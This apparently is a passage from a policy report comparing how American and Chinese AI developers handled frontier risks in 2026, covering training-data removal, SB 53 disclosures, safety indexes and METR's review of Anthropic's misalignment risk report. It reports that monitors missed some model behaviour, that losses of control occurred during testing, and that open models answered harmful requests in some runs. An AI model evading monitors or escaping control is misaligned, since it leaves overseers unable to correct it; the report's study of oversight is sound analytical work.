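Even the lost part may be easy to recover. If the model had an 81 percent chance on every task and its attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts would be:

*1 − 0.19^2 ≈ 0.96*

That is better than the unrestricted model would do in one attempt. In practice, most failures probably occur on the hardest tasks, so a second attempt would help less than this.

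The British result in December supports the same conclusion, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks. Hacking ability probably comes largely from general strength in coding and reasoning, which is the explanation Anthropic gave in April for Mythos Preview. Moonshot can delete descriptions of attacks from the training data, but it can't delete everything that teaches a model how software works without ruining its main product.

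Removing the material was still better than relying on filters that users could discard, because the removal also affects downloaded copies. Moonshot also accepted a lower score on a test that some customers care about. But it published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the launch, and UK AISI announced its result more than a month later, in December, too late to affect the decision to publish.

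### What American developers publish

Large developers covered by SB 53 must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), for example, describes a framework that covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Much of the framework follows a policy that Anthropic had published voluntarily since 2023, so the law's main effect on Anthropic was to make existing promises enforceable. The law probably had more effect on companies that had promised less.

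An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), suggests why enforceability could matter. Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on whether public evidence showed they had kept promises made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. The study mainly measures public proof of compliance, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly.

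SB 53 has the same problem. Outsiders can check whether a company has put a framework and a model report on its website, but they cannot read the confidential summaries of internal risk that go to the state. An absence of public fines is weak evidence that companies are obeying the law.

American developers also did more than the law required in the fall. 刘 reports that OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. SB 53 required neither delay. Such delays put a company at a disadvantage in a close race, although outsiders cannot tell whether safety was the only reason for them.

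### METR's review of Anthropic

The best available test of self-assessment is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) was low as of July. METR examined the evidence, including examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report.

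METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That distinction matters a great deal for the next model, because the limit on capability disappears as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

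The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so in this case the redactions made the company look safer. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for them, since a list of what its monitors missed would help anyone trying to evade the monitors. SB 53 allows redactions for such reasons but does not require an independent reader to check whether the remaining text gives a fair impression.

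In November METR reviewed a second part of Anthropic's self-assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its own estimate, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic's public assessment had changed within three months, though the sequence doesn't prove that METR caused the change.

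METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports with the company's permission. Anthropic should not look worse than its competitors merely because it allowed the reviews, which are better evidence about self-assessment in general. If a developer that invites outside criticism can still publish a report with these faults, regulators have little reason to assume that developers who don't invite it have done better.

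### Comparisons across the two countries

Two indexes from December 2025 scored both American and Chinese developers. For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked outside experts to grade eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from the Stanford research center CRFM, gave 13 companies a score out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclosed about matters such as training data, computing, risks and use. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* contains its evidence on one of those companies, DeepSeek.

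| Company | Country | Safety index grade | Transparency score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 35 |
| Google | United States | C | 41 |
| Meta | United States | D | 31 |
| xAI | United States | D | 14 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 32 |
| Z.ai | China | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba | China | D− | 26 |

American companies received the three best safety grades, but Meta and xAI did about as badly as the Chinese companies. In the transparency index, the five American companies in the table average 33 points and the two Chinese companies 29. DeepSeek scored only three points below OpenAI and more than twice as high as xAI. IBM, which does not compete at the frontier, led the index with 95. The differences among American companies are much larger than the difference between the countries, and a sample of two or three Chinese developers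 is too small to show much about the rest.

Companies score better on both indexes if they explain themselves in public, especially in English. For example, the evidence that Stanford CRFM collected on DeepSeek includes the English edition of its privacy policy. A Chinese developer's most detailed safety documents may be the ones it files with the CAC, which outsiders cannot read or score. In an earlier edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which it said are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also acknowledged that Chinese companies already face regulation.

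The indexes also came out shortly before SB 53 took effect and a year before DeepSeek's new policy. DeepSeek would presumably get a better grade for its safety framework today, since it now has one.

Testing the models directly avoids the language problem. In December the evaluation company Arena selected 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real sessions with AI agents and replayed them on 15 open-weight models in a sandbox. The models responded to the requests in about 15 percent of runs, and the share rose with repeated attempts, according to 凤凰网科技. But most of the strongest American models are not open-weight, so the test cannot show which country's developers are more careful.

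### Why the companies behave differently

The law explains the routine work best. Chinese developers prepare question banks about forbidden content because they cannot get a filing number without them, and large developers in California publish frameworks because SB 53 makes them. It explains the more unusual decisions rather badly:

| Developer | Decision in 2026 | Did an AI law require it? |
|---|---|---|
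| DeepSeek | Stricter approval for its most capable open models | No, though it had to have an ethics committee |
| MiniMax | Delayed M4's weights and restricted its hacking abilities | No |
| Moonshot | Removed cyberattack material from training data | No |
| Anthropic | Restricted Mythos Preview and delayed its next training run | No |
| OpenAI | Limited the first release of GPT-5.6 | No, but the government asked |

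Official pressure probably explains some of the Chinese companies' decisions, which came soon after Framework 3.0, the draft export controls and the state security minister's warning about AI hacking. MiniMax's choice to offer M4's hacking abilities only to institutions in China fits the draft controls particularly well. But no public document shows an official telling any of the three companies what to do, and each also had a newly dangerous model to worry about.

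Government pressure can lead companies to disclose less, as well as make them safer. DIGITIMES reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks but had not published the details. Experts it cited thought that Beijing's vigilance about AI led Chinese companies to withhold such information to avoid damaging market confidence. If so, the amount Chinese companies publish is a poor guide to how much they test.

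The same report contrasts this with American companies, which publish risk assessments partly to help with fundraising. Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, which fits this explanation because a company must warn investors about serious risks. Investors may be starting to matter in China too. A Yicai headline from November, two weeks before DeepSeek's policy appeared, refers to 31 investors in a large DeepSeek funding round. There is less evidence that ordinary customers demand caution, and many want a model that refuses less.

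Distance from the frontier explains the timing fairly well. A developer whose best model is poor at hacking loses nothing by leaving it unrestricted. Moonshot's previous model scored 33 percent on the hacking test, and the company started removing attack material for a model that would otherwise have scored 90.5 percent. DeepSeek's requirements explicitly become stricter as a model approaches the best in the world. But Chinese companies had begun to address the subject before 2026. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared these commitments with Western ones when Chinese open models were beginning to rival OpenAI's o1.

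The open-weight business model best explains the form of the safeguards. Anthropic can monitor its customers, close their accounts and improve its filters after launch. An open-weight developer has to build its safeguards into the model or withhold the weights, and all three Chinese developers did one or the other.

An American example supports this explanation. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered some dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot later did. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers also retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared it with one of OpenAI's closed models and with the best open-weight models. DeepSeek now uses the same two reference points for its tiers. OpenAI was subject to American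 law and had American customers, but it took much the same approach to an open model as the Chinese developers did.

No one can measure these explanations separately, because Chinese models improved, officials became more worried and new rules appeared, all within about six months.

### Whether China has the stronger controls

Supporters of this view are right about public chatbots, because the CAC can hold one back before launch and suspend it afterward, and no American agency has equivalent powers. Police also found that operators concentrated on making models say fewer wrong things, which suggests that the controls affect what companies do, at least for the content officials test.

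The view is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's own committee decides whether a model that can help with a cyberattack is safe to publish, and MiniMax chose for itself what to remove from M4. In 2025, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba wrote that the filing system was growing quickly but remained opaque to developers, and that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks without proper monitoring, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025).

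The recent restrictions are real but voluntary. If a competitor gains customers by publishing everything at once, MiniMax and DeepSeek will be free to do the same. State media present the restrictions as a sign of the industry's maturity, and an academic quoted by Ma in the state-run Global Times says they highlight Chinese companies' "transparency and responsibility."

### Whether American companies are more transparent

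The leading American developers publish more than their Chinese counterparts about how they look for dangers and what they find. Anthropic wrote a risk report and let METR examine it, so the public knows that the report had serious weaknesses. Outsiders cannot criticize DeepSeek's 2025 evaluation in the same way because DeepSeek did not publish it.

"American companies" is too broad, though, as xAI's 14 points show. The information is also selective. California alleges that OpenAI did not tell the public about most of its losses of control during testing, and METR found that Anthropic's public evidence gave too favorable a picture of its monitoring.

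Chinese developers are more open with model weights, a form of openness that document-based indexes capture poorly. As DeepSeek argues, publishing weights lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can test Kimi K3.1 Pro for as long as they like, without its filters or Moonshot's permission. By contrast, METR needed Anthropic's agreement to study its internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about the company's rate of progress. Researchers can therefore learn more about a finished model's behavior from Moonshot's weights, although they can learn more about how a developer judges its own risks from Anthropic. But outside researchers can test the weights only once they are available to everyone.
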